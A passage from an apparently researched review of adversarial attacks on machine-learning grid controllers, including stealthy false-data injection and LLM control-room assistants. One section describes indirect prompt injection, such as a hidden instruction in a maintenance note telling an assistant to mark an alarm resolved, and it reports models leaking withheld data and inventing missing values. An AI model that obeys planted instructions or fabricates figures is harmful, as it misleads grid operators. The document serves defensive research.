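The topology agent lost 79 per cent of its reward and 73 per cent of its survival time, but it was already weak. Without an attack, it kept the grid running for only about 18 steps on average, or an hour and a half. On a different grid, the best agents that Lehna and colleagues tested completed four of the 24 scenarios, each about a week long, in every run.

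The published spread of the survival times is also wrong. For random noise, Chen and colleagues report an average of 14.4 steps over 200 tests, with a standard deviation of 495. Because no run can last less than zero steps, the standard deviation could be at most about 204, and only if one run accounted for all the steps. The published figures may be variances, in which case the survival times varied far less than reported.

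In the topology task, the estimated values of the agent's best few actions were very close, so a small perturbation was enough to change which one ranked highest. If two actions really are almost equally good, swapping them does little harm, so the number of changed actions is a poor measure of the damage.

### Three attackers and one agent

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but does not specify how to measure robustness, so Tjhay and colleagues propose several measures that separate changed actions from their consequences. They tested the curriculum agent in Grid2Op on a 14-node grid, using three programs to falsify its observations. They averaged the results over 35 runs of up to 8,064 steps, or four weeks.

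One method imitates faults in SCADA or state estimation. At each step, it has a 20 to 100 per cent chance, depending on the researchers' setting, of corrupting a randomly chosen reading. In a fifth of cases it sets the reading to zero, as if a meter had failed, and otherwise it multiplies the reading by a random factor. Each fault lasts 30 minutes on average, so at the highest rate about six faults are active at a time.

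Another program uses estimated gradients to lower the agent's score for its best action. At every step, it makes a series of small changes to the whole observation. It may change each reading by at most 10 per cent, so a flow of 50 MW can appear as anything from 45 to 55 MW. Tjhay and colleagues take this cap from Zheng and colleagues, who stated that AC state estimation cannot detect changes up to that size. Whether that is true depends on which readings change together.

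The learned attacker is itself trained by reinforcement learning, to choose both the moment and the type of attack. It can do nothing, replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number, or use gradients to push the agent towards a particular action. It learns the value of each perturbation $p$ in much the same way as an ordinary agent learns the value of an action:

$$Q(s, p) \leftarrow Q(s, p) + \alpha \big( R + \gamma \max_{p'} Q(s', p') - Q(s, p) \big)$$

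Here $R$ is the immediate harm, $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning. Suppose a perturbation has a value of 10 and does only 2 units of harm now, but leads to a state in which the best next perturbation has a value of 20. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, its value rises to 10 + 0.1 × (2 + 18 − 10) = 11. The attacker can therefore learn to choose perturbations that do little harm now but make a later attack more harmful. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) had also used one learned agent to find harmful actions against another.

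With random faults at the 20 per cent rate, the agent kept the grid running for about 95 per cent of its normal time. Total reward and survival time mostly stayed above 90 per cent of normal under random faults and the gradient attack, except when a new fault occurred at every step. Both measures fell below 30 per cent of normal under the learned attacker.

Other measures help to explain the difference. The similarity score compares the action the agent took with the one it would have taken on correct data. It averages the share of switching changes that the two actions have in common and the share of substations, and counts near matches as half. If both actions move two lines at the same substation but share only one of those moves, and there are no near matches, the score is (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75. The reward gap is the area between the reward curves with and without the attack. The last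 column gives the average number of steps the grid took to recover, judged by how closely its state resembled the state in a run without the attack:

| Attacker | Actions changed per 1,000 steps | Similarity of changed actions | Reward gap per 1,000 steps | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random faults, 20% | 6.1 | 0.005 | 47 | 331 |
| Random faults, 100% | 33.7 | 0.004 | 78 | 304 |
| Gradients | 1.7 | 0.240 | 10 | 452 |
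| Learned attacker | 53.4 | 0.025 | 109 | 1,057 |

The learned attacker changed only about 1.6 times as many of the controller's actions as the most frequent random faults did, but it caused far more damage, which suggests that its attacks were well timed and well targeted. The gradient attack altered the observation at every step but changed fewer than two actions in a thousand, and the new actions were comparatively similar to the original ones.

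The agent's 90 per cent rule probably explains part of this. Most of the time no line is near its limit, so the agent does not use the neural network. The gradient attack targets the network's scores and takes no account of the rule. Random faults can trigger the rule, because a flow reading that is much too high makes the agent act when it should have waited. Waiting has nothing in common with any switching action, which would account for the very low similarity scores. These false triggers would also explain why the agent earned much less reward per action under random faults.

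Reward per action, which is the total reward divided by the number of times the agent acted, rose to more than 120 per cent of normal under the gradient attack. Since the total barely changed, the agent must have acted less often. For example, an agent that normally earns 1,000 points with 100 actions scores 10 per action, but if it earns 950 points with 75 actions, it scores 12.7. Tjhay and colleagues count this in the agent's favour. It could also mean that the agent normally switches more than it needs to, or that it skipped precautions that happened not to matter in these runs.

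### Recovery

Tjhay and colleagues measure resilience separately, as the ability to recover after performance has dropped. They record how long the reward takes to fall to its lowest point and how long it then takes to recover. In one run with the gradient attack, the reward fell for about 190 steps (16 hours) and recovered over the next 110 (9 hours).

Averaged over all runs, these times differed little between attackers. The fall lasted between 424 and 480 steps under every type of attack and was shortest under the learned attacker, which also caused the fewest falls per 1,000 steps. This is probably because a blackout ends the run, so the worst failures never appear as a long decline. A grid company that looked only at these two figures might conclude that the learned attacker was the mildest of the three.

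The reward gap under random faults also shows no clear trend. It was largest, at 146, at the 40 per cent rate and only 78 at the 100 per cent rate. With 35 runs for each setting, these differences may be mostly chance.

The table's last column compares the state of the grid itself, which gives a clearer picture. After a disruption by the learned attacker, the grid took an average of 1,057 steps, or more than three and a half days, to return to its closest match with the undisturbed run. Recovery times varied widely. In one run, the agent recovered from a large disruption within about 20 steps but later needed about 200 to recover from a smaller one.

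Two features of the experiment limit how far the learned attacker's results apply to real control rooms. The 10 per cent cap applied only to its gradient-based perturbations, so the attacker could also replace readings with zero or a very large number. A simple plausibility check would catch many of those values, and Tjhay and colleagues do not report how often the attacker used them. The agent also acted alone in the simulator, whereas the tool they have in mind recommends actions to an operator, who can accept them, ask for an explanation or look for an alternative. An operator might stop a series of wrong actions early, as long as the display shows the true state of the grid.

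The tests are still useful for finding weak points. Tjhay and colleagues counted how often a significant change to each reading coincided with a changed action, and identified certain power lines and the demand at one substation as especially sensitive. A grid company could give those measurements extra protection. It would still have to decide what scores an agent needs to be certified, because the researchers leave those thresholds to future work.

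### Attacks that respect the physics

Readings that are each changed by no more than 5 or 10 per cent may still be inconsistent with one another. As the junction example in the second section showed, bad-data detection can flag a small inconsistent change and miss a larger consistent one. In *Physics-Constrained Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based SCOPF* (security-constrained OPF), Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2023) therefore designed an attack that satisfies the grid's nonlinear equations while steering the agent towards a chosen action.

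The attack targeted the winning agents from three "Learning to Run a Power Network" contests, one in 2019 and two in 2020. It evaded bad-data detection and still severely affected the agents' control of the grid. This is stronger evidence than the study by Chen and colleagues, because the agents were among the best of their time and the false readings had to pass the grid company's own test. The attacker also needs more knowledge, because making false readings consistent with the grid's equations requires knowing those equations.

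Emergency control, which tries to return the grid to a stable state after a serious disturbance, faces a similar threat. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Emergency Control*, Wan and colleagues (2022) designed attacks that prevent this recovery and tested them on a standard reliability test grid. They report success in both white-box and black-box settings. An operator would have much less time to intervene than in congestion management, where decisions come every five minutes.

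### Local networks and batteries

Some of the more detailed experiments use systems far smaller than a transmission grid. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) reports attacks on a learned voltage controller for a 123-node distribution network with twenty solar installations. It compares the fast gradient sign method, which perturbs the input in a single step, with a method that refines the perturbation over several steps. The refined perturbations were less than half as large but lowered the controller's estimated values more. The one-step attack is therefore a fairly easy test of a controller's robustness.

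In *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024) studied an agent that charges and discharges a single building's battery, using real data from California. Their results provide little evidence about line overloads, but they clearly show that an attack can change almost every action and achieve little. Without an attack, the agent reduced electricity consumption to 88 per cent of what the building would have used without a learned controller. A white-box attack that changed about 99 per cent of the agent's actions raised this only to 91 per cent. The agent could choose among 20 levels of charging and discharging, and the attack usually moved it to a neighbouring level.

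When the attack instead forced the most harmful action at each step, consumption rose to 327 per cent. That required perturbations about ten times as large, with temperature readings wrong by several degrees at every step, so the attack was obvious from the data. Broda-Milian and colleagues then tried a compromise they call the bifurcation method, which sorts all actions into charging and discharging and tries only to switch the agent from one to the other. Against an agent that could choose any level of charging, and with perturbations of up to 5 per cent of each reading's range, this reversed 96 per cent of decisions, compared with 27 per cent for a direct attack. Consumption rose to 124 per cent, compared with 102 per cent under the direct attack.

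Agents with a fixed set of charging levels were much more robust. In a less noticeable version of the attack, consumption rose by 10.4 percentage points for an agent with continuous actions and by 2.5 points for one trained by the same method with fixed levels. Topology agents also choose from a fixed set, but they may not be as robust, because two switching actions with similar scores can send power along quite different routes, whereas neighbouring charging levels have nearly the same effect.

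Broda-Milian and colleagues also tested a black-box attack that does not need to query the agent. The attacker records the agent's observations and actions, trains a neural network to imitate the agent, and uses the imitation to design the perturbations. This is more realistic for a controller inside a dispatch centre, although the attacker must still be able to read and alter the controller's inputs. To cancel the agent's benefit, the attacker had to change readings by up to about 13 per cent of their range when the agent chose among fixed charging levels, and by 5 or 6 per cent when it chose from a continuous range.

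Attacking a controller over many steps also leaves more evidence. When Broda-Milian and colleagues kept the perturbations to 3 per cent or less, a statistical test could not distinguish the false observations from the true ones. But the attack designed each observation separately, so the false readings changed more from one step to the next than the true ones did. The same test found a clear difference when applied to these changes. A real defender, however, would not have the true observations for comparison. The test also needed a large set of readings, and a few well-timed false ones might cause the damage before enough had been collected.

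## What new risks do language-model assistants bring to the control room?

The attacks described so far change numbers, such as temperatures or line flows. Language-model assistants also read alarms, messages and procedures, so an attacker can try to mislead them with words. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It gives a text of $T$ tokens the probability

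$$p(w_{1:T}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

where $w_t$ is the token at position $t$. Nothing in this formula makes a predicted number obey the equations of the grid. It also makes no distinction between the grid company's instructions, the operator's question and a document that the assistant has opened, because all of them are simply earlier tokens.

### What the prototypes do and how researchers tested them

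The simplest assistants answer questions from documents. A search program finds the relevant passages of a grid code or operating procedure, and the model writes its answer from them. The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a voltage that has been 6.2 per cent above nominal for 90 seconds. The assistant reports that the grid code allows 5 per cent and requires the operator to curtail local generation after 60 seconds, and it cites the clause.

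Other assistants pass calculations to conventional programs. Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) describe one, GridMind, that solves OPF problems and simulates the loss of each line. If the operator asks to raise the demand at one node to 50 MW, the language model chooses which program to run, passes on the change and puts the result into words. All six language models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, solved the 118-node case every time. GridMind instructs the model never to invent solver results, but this cannot guarantee compliance because the model treats the instruction as more text to continue. The prototype also logs what Jin and colleagues call "occasional factual slips".

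Rojas and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on randomly varied cases from four test grids, with and without access to a power-flow program. On the 118-node grid, the line flows that the models produced on their own were wrong by 54 to 99 MW on average. With access to the program, the average error was at most 0.0025 MW, because the program did the calculation. The tutorial proposes that an assistant should report a number only if a trusted program computed it and it passed a check.

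Finding a remedy proved harder than calculating flows. In another of the tutorial's tests, an assistant built on the older GPT-4o received 39 cases, most of them with overloads, voltage problems or no power-flow solution. It could simulate an action, check the result and try again. It removed every violation in 17 cases and cut the total number of violations from 497 to 237. It fully repaired 62 per cent of cases on a 14-node grid but 23 per cent on a 57-node grid. A language model without the simulator repaired only three cases, but it had just one attempt at each, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the simulator from that of the extra attempts.

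In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, Chehade and Zhu (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini to draft switching plans for a 118-node grid, using plans from a conventional optimiser. The plans are for when a grid company shuts down lines to reduce wildfire risk, since opening as many as three more can sometimes avoid disconnecting customers. AC power-flow calculations failed for half of the original model's plans, compared with less than a tenth of those from the fine-tuned versions. Plans from an ordinary neural network with one hidden layer failed least often. In the cases that all the trained models solved, one of the language models typically kept voltages closer to nominal than the neural network did. The assistant's input lists which lines are out of service but gives no demand figures or line limits, so it cannot adapt a plan to the demand.

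*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) tests a control-room assistant on a 35-node model of the Greek transmission grid. The assistant has nine tools, which retrieve measurements and notifications, describe the network, run simulations and start forecasts. None operates real equipment. The language model chooses a tool and its settings, and separate software checks each call and inserts the resulting numbers into the answer.

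The main test ran 118 tasks five times with Mistral-Nemo, a small model that a grid company can run on its own computers. The tasks included routine questions, missing data, failed services and deliberate attacks. The assistant completed 93.7 per cent of the 590 runs. In a further 1,416 runs with four small models, the success rate ranged from 89.8 to 94.1 per cent. No operators took part in either set of runs. The tasks also had limited variety, because only 87 of the 118 requests had distinct wording and all twelve multi-step tasks used the same two tools in the same order.

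### When text becomes an instruction

In the economic dispatch program from the first section, a false demand $d_n$ can produce the wrong schedule, but it can't change the objective of minimising cost, because the program keeps its instructions separate from its data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) and *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) both point out that language-model assistants don't reliably separate the two. An attacker can exploit this through indirect prompt injection, which means placing an instruction in material that the assistant will read. According to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), the instruction can influence which tool the assistant calls, the settings it passes to that tool or how it interprets the result.

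A contractor's maintenance note about a transformer could end with a sentence telling any automated reader to list the transformer's alarm as resolved. An operator who read the note would find that sentence odd, but an assistant summarising 200 notes at the start of a shift might follow it. The operator would then see a list that looked complete but omitted an open alarm.

Bad-data detection can't test a sentence, just as it can't test a temperature forecast, and a sentence has no plausible range to check. The attacker needs only some idea of the assistant's task and a place to put text that the assistant will read, and can do without gradients or a network model.

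Li, Yang and Sun (2024), in *Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid*, tested this on a simple task. Five language models had to decide whether each of 423 short news messages described an incident at a renewable energy facility. The simulated attacker could add text to the messages but could not see the models' answers. One version of the attack aimed to make every answer "yes", another to make every answer "no", and a third to reverse the answers. The accuracy was:

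| Model | No attack | Always "yes" | Always "no" | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 89.1% | 47.7% | 52.2% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4 | 93.8% | 48.9% | 52.2% | 43.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.9% | 47.8% | 52.2% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 90.1% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.8% | 48.0% | 52.2% | 35.0% |

All five models missed every one of the roughly 200 real incidents, so their accuracy of 52.2 per cent is only the share of messages for which "no" was the right answer. The "yes" attack worked almost as completely, except that Gemini 2.0 still rejected about 49 of the 221 unrelated messages. The third attack worked only in part. GPT-4's accuracy would have been 6.2 per cent if it had reversed all its answers.

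Li and colleagues also tested an assistant that held metering data and was supposed to give only summaries. Each of the five models refused a direct request for the data in 100 tests, but disclosed it in every test under attack.

These are measured results, but the classification task is far simpler than dispatch, and the tests included no separate defence. The models date from 2022 to early 2025, and current models may resist these particular attacks better than the table suggests. Newer products have not solved the problem, however. *Skill-Inject* (2026) reports that widely used assistants, including GitHub Copilot and Microsoft Copilot, remain vulnerable, and that the software-security organisation OWASP ranked prompt injection as the top threat to language-model applications in 2025.

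The Greek prototype's tests included one task with an instruction hidden in the description of a piece of grid equipment. The instruction reached the model each time, but no unauthorised action followed. The evidence is limited because the main test ran that task only five times. The surrounding software also restricts which tools the model can run, but not what the model writes about their results.

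Some assistants keep notes between tasks, which could make an injected instruction last longer. Rojas and colleagues warn that a faulty rule drawn from one episode can affect every later run. If the contractor's note led the assistant to write in its own records that this type of alarm is harmless, deleting the contractor's note would not remove that record. The effect would resemble poisoning, although the model's parameters would be unchanged.

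### The right solver with the wrong data

An assistant can also mislead the operator by giving a correct program the wrong input. In the first section's example of the city, generator A can securely send 80 MW, and generator B needs four hours to start. The operator asks whether A alone will be enough at 18:00, when the city will need 85 MW. The assistant runs the simulation for 17:00, when the city needs only 75 MW. The program correctly finds that either circuit could carry the load alone, so the operator leaves B switched off.

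Mylonas and colleagues found errors of this kind without any attack: in 11 of 310 routine runs, the assistant chose the wrong data or settings. Five times it retrieved a similar but wrong series, such as a forecast of generation instead of demand. It also ran three simulations for a neighbouring hour, used the wrong start date in two requests, and once returned the wrong number of notifications. All 11 answers passed the check on where their numbers came from, because the numbers were real results for a different question. The answers showed the source and settings, so a careful reader could have noticed the errors.

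At an error rate of 3.5 per cent, an operator who asked 20 such questions during a shift would have about an even chance of receiving at least one wrong answer, if the errors were independent.

A simulation may be unrealistic even if the assistant chooses the right tool and the right hour. The Greek prototype simulates an hour by dividing the measured national demand equally among the 20 loads in its grid model. If it did this for the city and the 15 MW town next to generator A, each would appear to use 50 MW. The circuits to the city would then look safe even though the city needs 85 MW. Checking that the assistant had copied the program's results correctly would not reveal this error, but a more detailed demand model would reduce it.

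The prototype's software prevents many invented numbers. When Mylonas and colleagues removed it and gave Mistral-Nemo the tools' raw output, the data supported every number in only 39 per cent of the model's answers. In all 30 runs with missing data, the model made up values instead of reporting the gap.

### A convincing explanation for the wrong action

A language model presents wrong numbers in the same way as right ones. Rojas and colleagues gave GPT-4o a textbook problem about three electrical loads. It correctly calculated an active power of 900 W and an apparent power of 913.2 VA. Together these determine the reactive power:

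$$Q = \sqrt{913.2^2 - 900^2} \approx 154.7 \text{ var}$$

The model answered 100 var, with no sign of doubt.

An assistant can mislead operators just as much by leaving something out. In the tutorial's test on electric car charging, GPT-4o without a solver produced schedules that cost an average of $95, compared with $101 for the optimal ones. But its schedules left 209 kWh of the requested energy undelivered, while the optimal ones left 28 kWh. An assistant that accurately reported the lower cost but omitted the shortfall would make GPT-4o's schedules look better than the optimal ones.

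Suppose a line is at 104 per cent of its limit and the operator asks the assistant for a remedy. The assistant compares two switching plans, one that would lower the load to 88 per cent and one that would lower it to 92. It recommends the first and explains clearly how power would shift to neighbouring lines. Its figures are correct, but the plan would leave a town connected by a single line, so a fault on that line would cut off the town. A topology agent could make the same mistake, but it would not supply an argument for the plan. The assistant's explanation covers only the overload, and the operator may accept the plan without looking for other weaknesses.

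*Grid-Agent* (2025) describes an assistant that proposes switching actions with step-by-step explanations, which the paper presents as essential for operator confidence. The paper leaves a rigorous comparison with conventional optimisation to future work, so operators might come to trust the assistant before anyone has measured how good its proposals are.

Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, distinguish explanations that offer testable evidence from those that only justify a decision afterwards. In the example, the operator could run a conventional simulation to test the claim that the plan survives the loss of any one line, but would have no way to test a claim that it "makes the best use of the network". Al-Refai and colleagues also warn that errors can build up when an assistant works through many steps. If the assistant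 misreads the first alarm, for example, that mistake could affect which simulation it runs and how it explains the result.

In the Greek prototype, the language model still writes the text around the numbers, so an answer can combine correct figures with a wrong conclusion. Mylonas and colleagues plan to test in a simulated control room whether operators notice when the assistant has used the wrong data.

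## How likely are such attacks outside simulation?

There is too little evidence to give a probability. In most of the experiments described so far, researchers gave the simulated attacker access and knowledge that a real attacker would have to obtain. The likelihood of a real attack depends on how hard these are to obtain, and on whether an attacker who had them would bother to mislead a model when they could, for example, open circuit breakers directly.

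### Five conditions at once

In the first section's city example, an attacker wants tomorrow's forecast to read 78 MW when demand will be 85 MW, so that generator B stays off. The attacker needs access to the forecaster's inputs, a rough idea of how the forecaster responds to them, and the knowledge that generator A can securely send at most 80 MW. The false inputs have to pass the grid company's checks on a day when demand will be slightly above 80 MW, and the error has to go unnoticed until it is too late to start B. Even then, protection relays, which automatically disconnect an overloaded line, may limit the damage to equipment, although disconnecting a line can spread an outage.

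If an attacker had an even chance of meeting each of these five conditions, and the chances were independent, all five would hold about 3 per cent of the time. But the conditions are related, since an intruder in the grid company's network might obtain the access, the knowledge and the information needed for good timing together. If those three conditions are treated as a single even chance, the overall probability rises to 12.5 per cent.

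Studies of attacks often assume several of these conditions. *ROAM* (2026), which concerns automatic frequency control, lists three things its attacker must do: obtain the settings of the bad-data detection, read live measurements, and craft false values that pass the test. It then assumes the attacker knows all the detection rules and has access to all the measurements. This is reasonable for testing a defence, because one that withstands a very strong attacker should also withstand weaker ones, but it provides little evidence of how common such strong attackers are.

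*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) disputes a related assumption in many learned attacks, which produce a false reading for every node. A grid company with a limited budget may have meters only at the critical nodes, and an outsider would rarely control every meter. The paper therefore gives its attacker write access to only some of the meters and no model of the network.

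Simulations often give attackers generous timing too. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* let the attacker act only once every few steps, partly to reflect practical limits. But even its black-box attacker could practise in the simulator beforehand, and rehearsing on a real grid would risk discovery.

### What an attack on a stability classifier requires

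Song, Tan and colleagues examined these assumptions for a single dispatch tool in *On Credibility of Adversarial Examples against Learning-Based Grid Voltage Stability Assessment*. The tool is a neural network that uses one second of voltage readings after a fault to predict whether voltages will recover. If it misses an instability, the response may come too late to prevent a blackout, while a false alarm may lead the grid company to disconnect customers unnecessarily.

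The researchers used commercial software to simulate 6,536 faults on a 39-node test grid. The neural network received 3,900 values per case, with 100 readings a second from each node, and classified 99.5 per cent of the validation cases correctly. The researchers then attacked it with six published methods. For each method, they recorded whether an attacker would need to read the true voltages, how many nodes' voltages the attacker would have to falsify, and whether the attacker would need the neural network's parameters or training data.

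Four of the methods design a new perturbation for each case. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, and projected gradient descent takes many small ones. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that reverses the answer, and the Carlini–Wagner method solves an optimisation problem for the same purpose. The other two methods are universal: the attacker prepares a perturbation in advance and uses it whatever the true voltages are. One adds up perturbations from many training cases, and the other trains a second neural network to generate them.

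| Method | Needs the true voltages first | Nodes falsified | Accuracy in white-box attack | Effective as black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | Yes | 20 | 45.5% | Yes |
| Projected gradient descent | Yes | 20 | 57.6% | Yes, with more nodes |
| DeepFool | Yes | 30 | 15.2% | No |
| Carlini–Wagner | Yes | 39 | 15.5% | No |
| Universal, accumulated | No | 25 | 50.0% | Yes |
| Universal, generated | No | 20 | 62.8% | Yes |

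With 15 nodes or fewer, none of the six did much harm, and accuracy never fell below 84.2 per cent. Song and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to falsify the voltages of about half the nodes. The attacker also has to choose the perturbation carefully, because random noise of up to the same size at every node left accuracy at 99.3 per cent.

They then judged how hard each requirement would be to meet. They thought secrecy about the model would offer little protection, because its parameters and training data change slowly and a patient intruder could obtain them, for instance by deceiving employees. Live access is harder to get. Someone inside the control centre's network could falsify every voltage, but would have little reason to, since they could change the classifier's result directly. An attacker on the communication links would have to intercept the messages and defeat their encryption.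 An attacker could also disturb the sensors with electromagnetic interference, but this takes considerable skill.

An attacker cannot use that third route with methods that need the true voltages. They cannot calculate the perturbation until the whole second of readings is available, so they have to hold back the data from all 39 nodes, alter them and send them on without causing suspicion. Song and colleagues therefore consider the universal attacks more credible. They consider them as credible as false data injection against state estimation, because there the attacker can also prepare the false vector without seeing the live readings.

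That comparison covers access but not detection. False data injection is designed to pass the residual test, but the four requirements in this study do not include passing any physical check. The attacks could change each voltage by up to 0.2 per unit (20 per cent of its nominal value). Voltages swing widely after a fault anyway, but shifts of that size at half the nodes could easily contradict the readings from the other half.

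The rule of thumb could also understate the risk. For each number of nodes, the researchers tested only one set, made up of the first nodes on the list. There are more than 635 million ways to choose 10 nodes out of 39, and some of those sets may be much more sensitive than the one tested. In the research on state estimation, attackers who could choose their meters needed far fewer of them.

Researchers disagree about which attackers matter. *QSTAformer* (2025), which proposes another voltage stability model, leaves black-box attacks out of its tests because they usually need many queries, which a grid company would notice. But Song and colleagues designed their black-box attacks on a substitute network, without querying the real one. With 20 nodes, the fast gradient sign method still reduced accuracy to 56.7 per cent. However, the substitute had the same structure and training data as the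 original, so this attacker knew much more than a typical outsider.

### Can state estimation miss a 10 per cent change?

Several of the controller experiments limited false readings to a fixed percentage, and the 10 per cent cap rests on Zheng and colleagues' claim that AC state estimation misses changes up to that size. As a general rule this is wrong, as the junction from the second section shows. Its meters read 61, 41 and 99 MW, and the test flags any residual longer than 4:

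| Change to the readings | Length of residual | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All three up 10% | 1.9 | Passes |
| Third up 10% | 3.98 | Barely passes |
| Third down 10% | 7.4 | Flagged |
| First two up 10%, third down 10% | 13.3 | Flagged |
| All three up 50% | 2.6 | Passes |

If the junction had only the first two meters, any change would pass, because there would be no third reading to check them against.

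On a large grid, whether an attack is detected also depends on how many readings it changes. Suppose a grid has 100 more readings than unknowns, and the company divides each residual by the meter's normal error before squaring and adding them. Without an attack the total is about 100, and a threshold of 136 gives a false alarm about 1 per cent of the time. If each meter's normal error is 2 per cent, changing one reading by 10 per cent, five times that error, adds at most 25 to the expected total, so the attack will often pass. Changing every reading by 10 per cent in random directions adds about 2,500.

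The assumption therefore holds best for a single false reading on a large grid, for places with few spare meters, and for changes that fit the grid's equations. Even then, a company that also checks readings one by one may catch the change. *Adversarial FDI Attack against AC State Estimation with ANN* (2019) notes that such checks easily detect excessive errors, and that an attacker does better to avoid the most precise meters. It adds that voltages normally stay within a narrow range, while voltage angles vary much more. A voltage of 1.00 per unit that appeared as 0.90 would look like an emergency, while a 10 per cent error in an angle might go unnoticed.

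Some newer studies replace the fixed percentage with explicit conditions. In *Learning Without Adversarial Training* (2026), the false readings must satisfy the AC equations, keep the residual at each node below a threshold, preserve the power exchanged with neighbouring grids and stay within operating limits. A stricter version also requires the pattern of residuals to resemble the normal one. Attacks that meet these conditions are more likely to pass a real check, but the attacker must know the network model or a good approximation of it.

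*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) calls an attack "physics-feasible" if the false readings are a valid operating point of the power-flow model in use, and distinguishes this from being stealthy under the AC model. False readings calculated with the simplified DC model can be physics-feasible and still fail a grid company's AC test.

### Attacks on record

The best-known attacks on power systems look quite different from these experiments. On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional distribution companies in Ukraine. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the US government's account, mentions no machine-learning model. It describes several people operating circuit breakers remotely, apparently with genuine login details they had obtained earlier. They struck the three companies within 30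 minutes of one another, then erased files and disabled equipment to slow the recovery. The account draws on interviews with company staff, and the investigators could not independently review the technical evidence.

E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) also concludes that the malware on the companies' computers could not have caused the outages by itself, and that the attackers caused them by using the control systems directly. E-ISAC is the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information, and SANS is a security training organisation. At one company, the attackers disconnected 30 substations for three hours. Staff switched to manual operation and restored power within hours. The attackers could have been inside the networks for six months or more, long enough to learn how the control systems worked.

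The attack on Ukraine's transmission grid on 17 December 2016 centred on a single substation. Slowik (2018) describes a relatively brief blackout that malware produced semi-autonomously, which doesn't mean the malware contained AI. According to E-ISAC's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017), the malware could send commands to circuit breakers using standard industrial protocols, and its code contained two dates in December. One security company said it had confirmed that the attackers used this malware, but the grid company had not confirmed it. E-ISAC rated the malware's role in the attack only as "possibly true".

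Dragos, the company that reported the confirmation, later argued that the attackers meant the blackout as a first step. It thinks they planned to disable protection equipment afterwards so that physical damage could follow, but failed to disable it. If that is right, the attackers had already considered how protection might limit the harm.

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a large combined heat and power plant and a manufacturing company in Poland, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, one of the country's national computer security response teams. At the wind and solar farms, the attackers got in through remote-access accounts that required no second proof of identity, and found equipment that still had its default passwords. They damaged the controllers that link the farms to the distribution companies. The companies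 lost contact with the farms, but generation continued. According to CERT Polska, even losing all the farms' output would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

At the large plant, security software stopped malware that had begun overwriting data on more than 100 computers. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed that attackers had shut down the steam turbine and water treatment system at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. They had entered through a private mobile network. The plant's operators responded quickly, so the outage was short and customers kept their heating.

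In these accounts, the attackers operated equipment, disabled it or destroyed data, none of which required a forecast or schedule to be wrong. The Polish attack could still have affected dispatch tools indirectly, because a forecasting tool that uses live output data from wind farms would have lost some of its inputs. Missing inputs are much easier to notice than plausible false values.

Zhang and colleagues cite attacks in Ukraine and Iran as evidence that security breaches are a real threat to power systems that use machine learning. The Ukrainian cases support the claim that attackers can get into grid companies' networks, but they don't show that an intruder would then choose to manipulate a learned model.

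The accounts above also don't show that such attacks have never happened. They cover only three well-documented cases, and investigators usually start from a visible event such as a blackout or a damaged controller. A false weather feed that only raised costs might never prompt an investigation. Confirming a case would require records of what the model received, what it should have received and how the difference changed the dispatch. None of the accounts includes such records.

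### Is it becoming easier?

The Polish attack is a small example of how AI can reduce the work of an intrusion. The malware at the manufacturing company included a function for overwriting files that CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote. The function skipped parts of each file, apparently to save time, but ran more slowly than overwriting the whole file would have. The attackers still did damage with it, and better models would probably write better code. Weak passwords had already made the wind and solar farms easy to enter, though, so AI would have saved the attackers less work there than at a well-protected site.

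Machine learning may also reduce how much an attacker has to know about the grid and the target model. The attacker in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* has no network model, and instead estimates from recorded readings how power flows respond to changes. According to *HKD-ACPA* (2026), most existing methods assume that the attacker either knows the target model's parameters or can repeatedly query it live. The attacker in that paper targets a learned detector of false data without querying it, by training a substitute on local measurements and the detector's past outputs.

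Both methods still depend on data outsiders don't normally have. A grid company's forecasts, state estimates and schedules mostly stay on its own network, and readings collected over a month may no longer match the grid's current layout. An attacker would also have trouble telling whether an attack had worked. Researchers can run a simulated attack thousands of times and see the resulting dispatch, whereas an outsider might see only a published market price, which many other factors also affect.

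Intruders who spend months inside a network could record the data these learned attacks need, which would remove much of this difficulty. At the large Polish plant, CERT Polska found suspicious activity dating back to March 2025, nine months before the destructive attack, although it could not fully confirm that the same people were responsible. The attackers in the wider campaign also searched stolen cloud accounts for documents about SCADA systems and modernising industrial networks.

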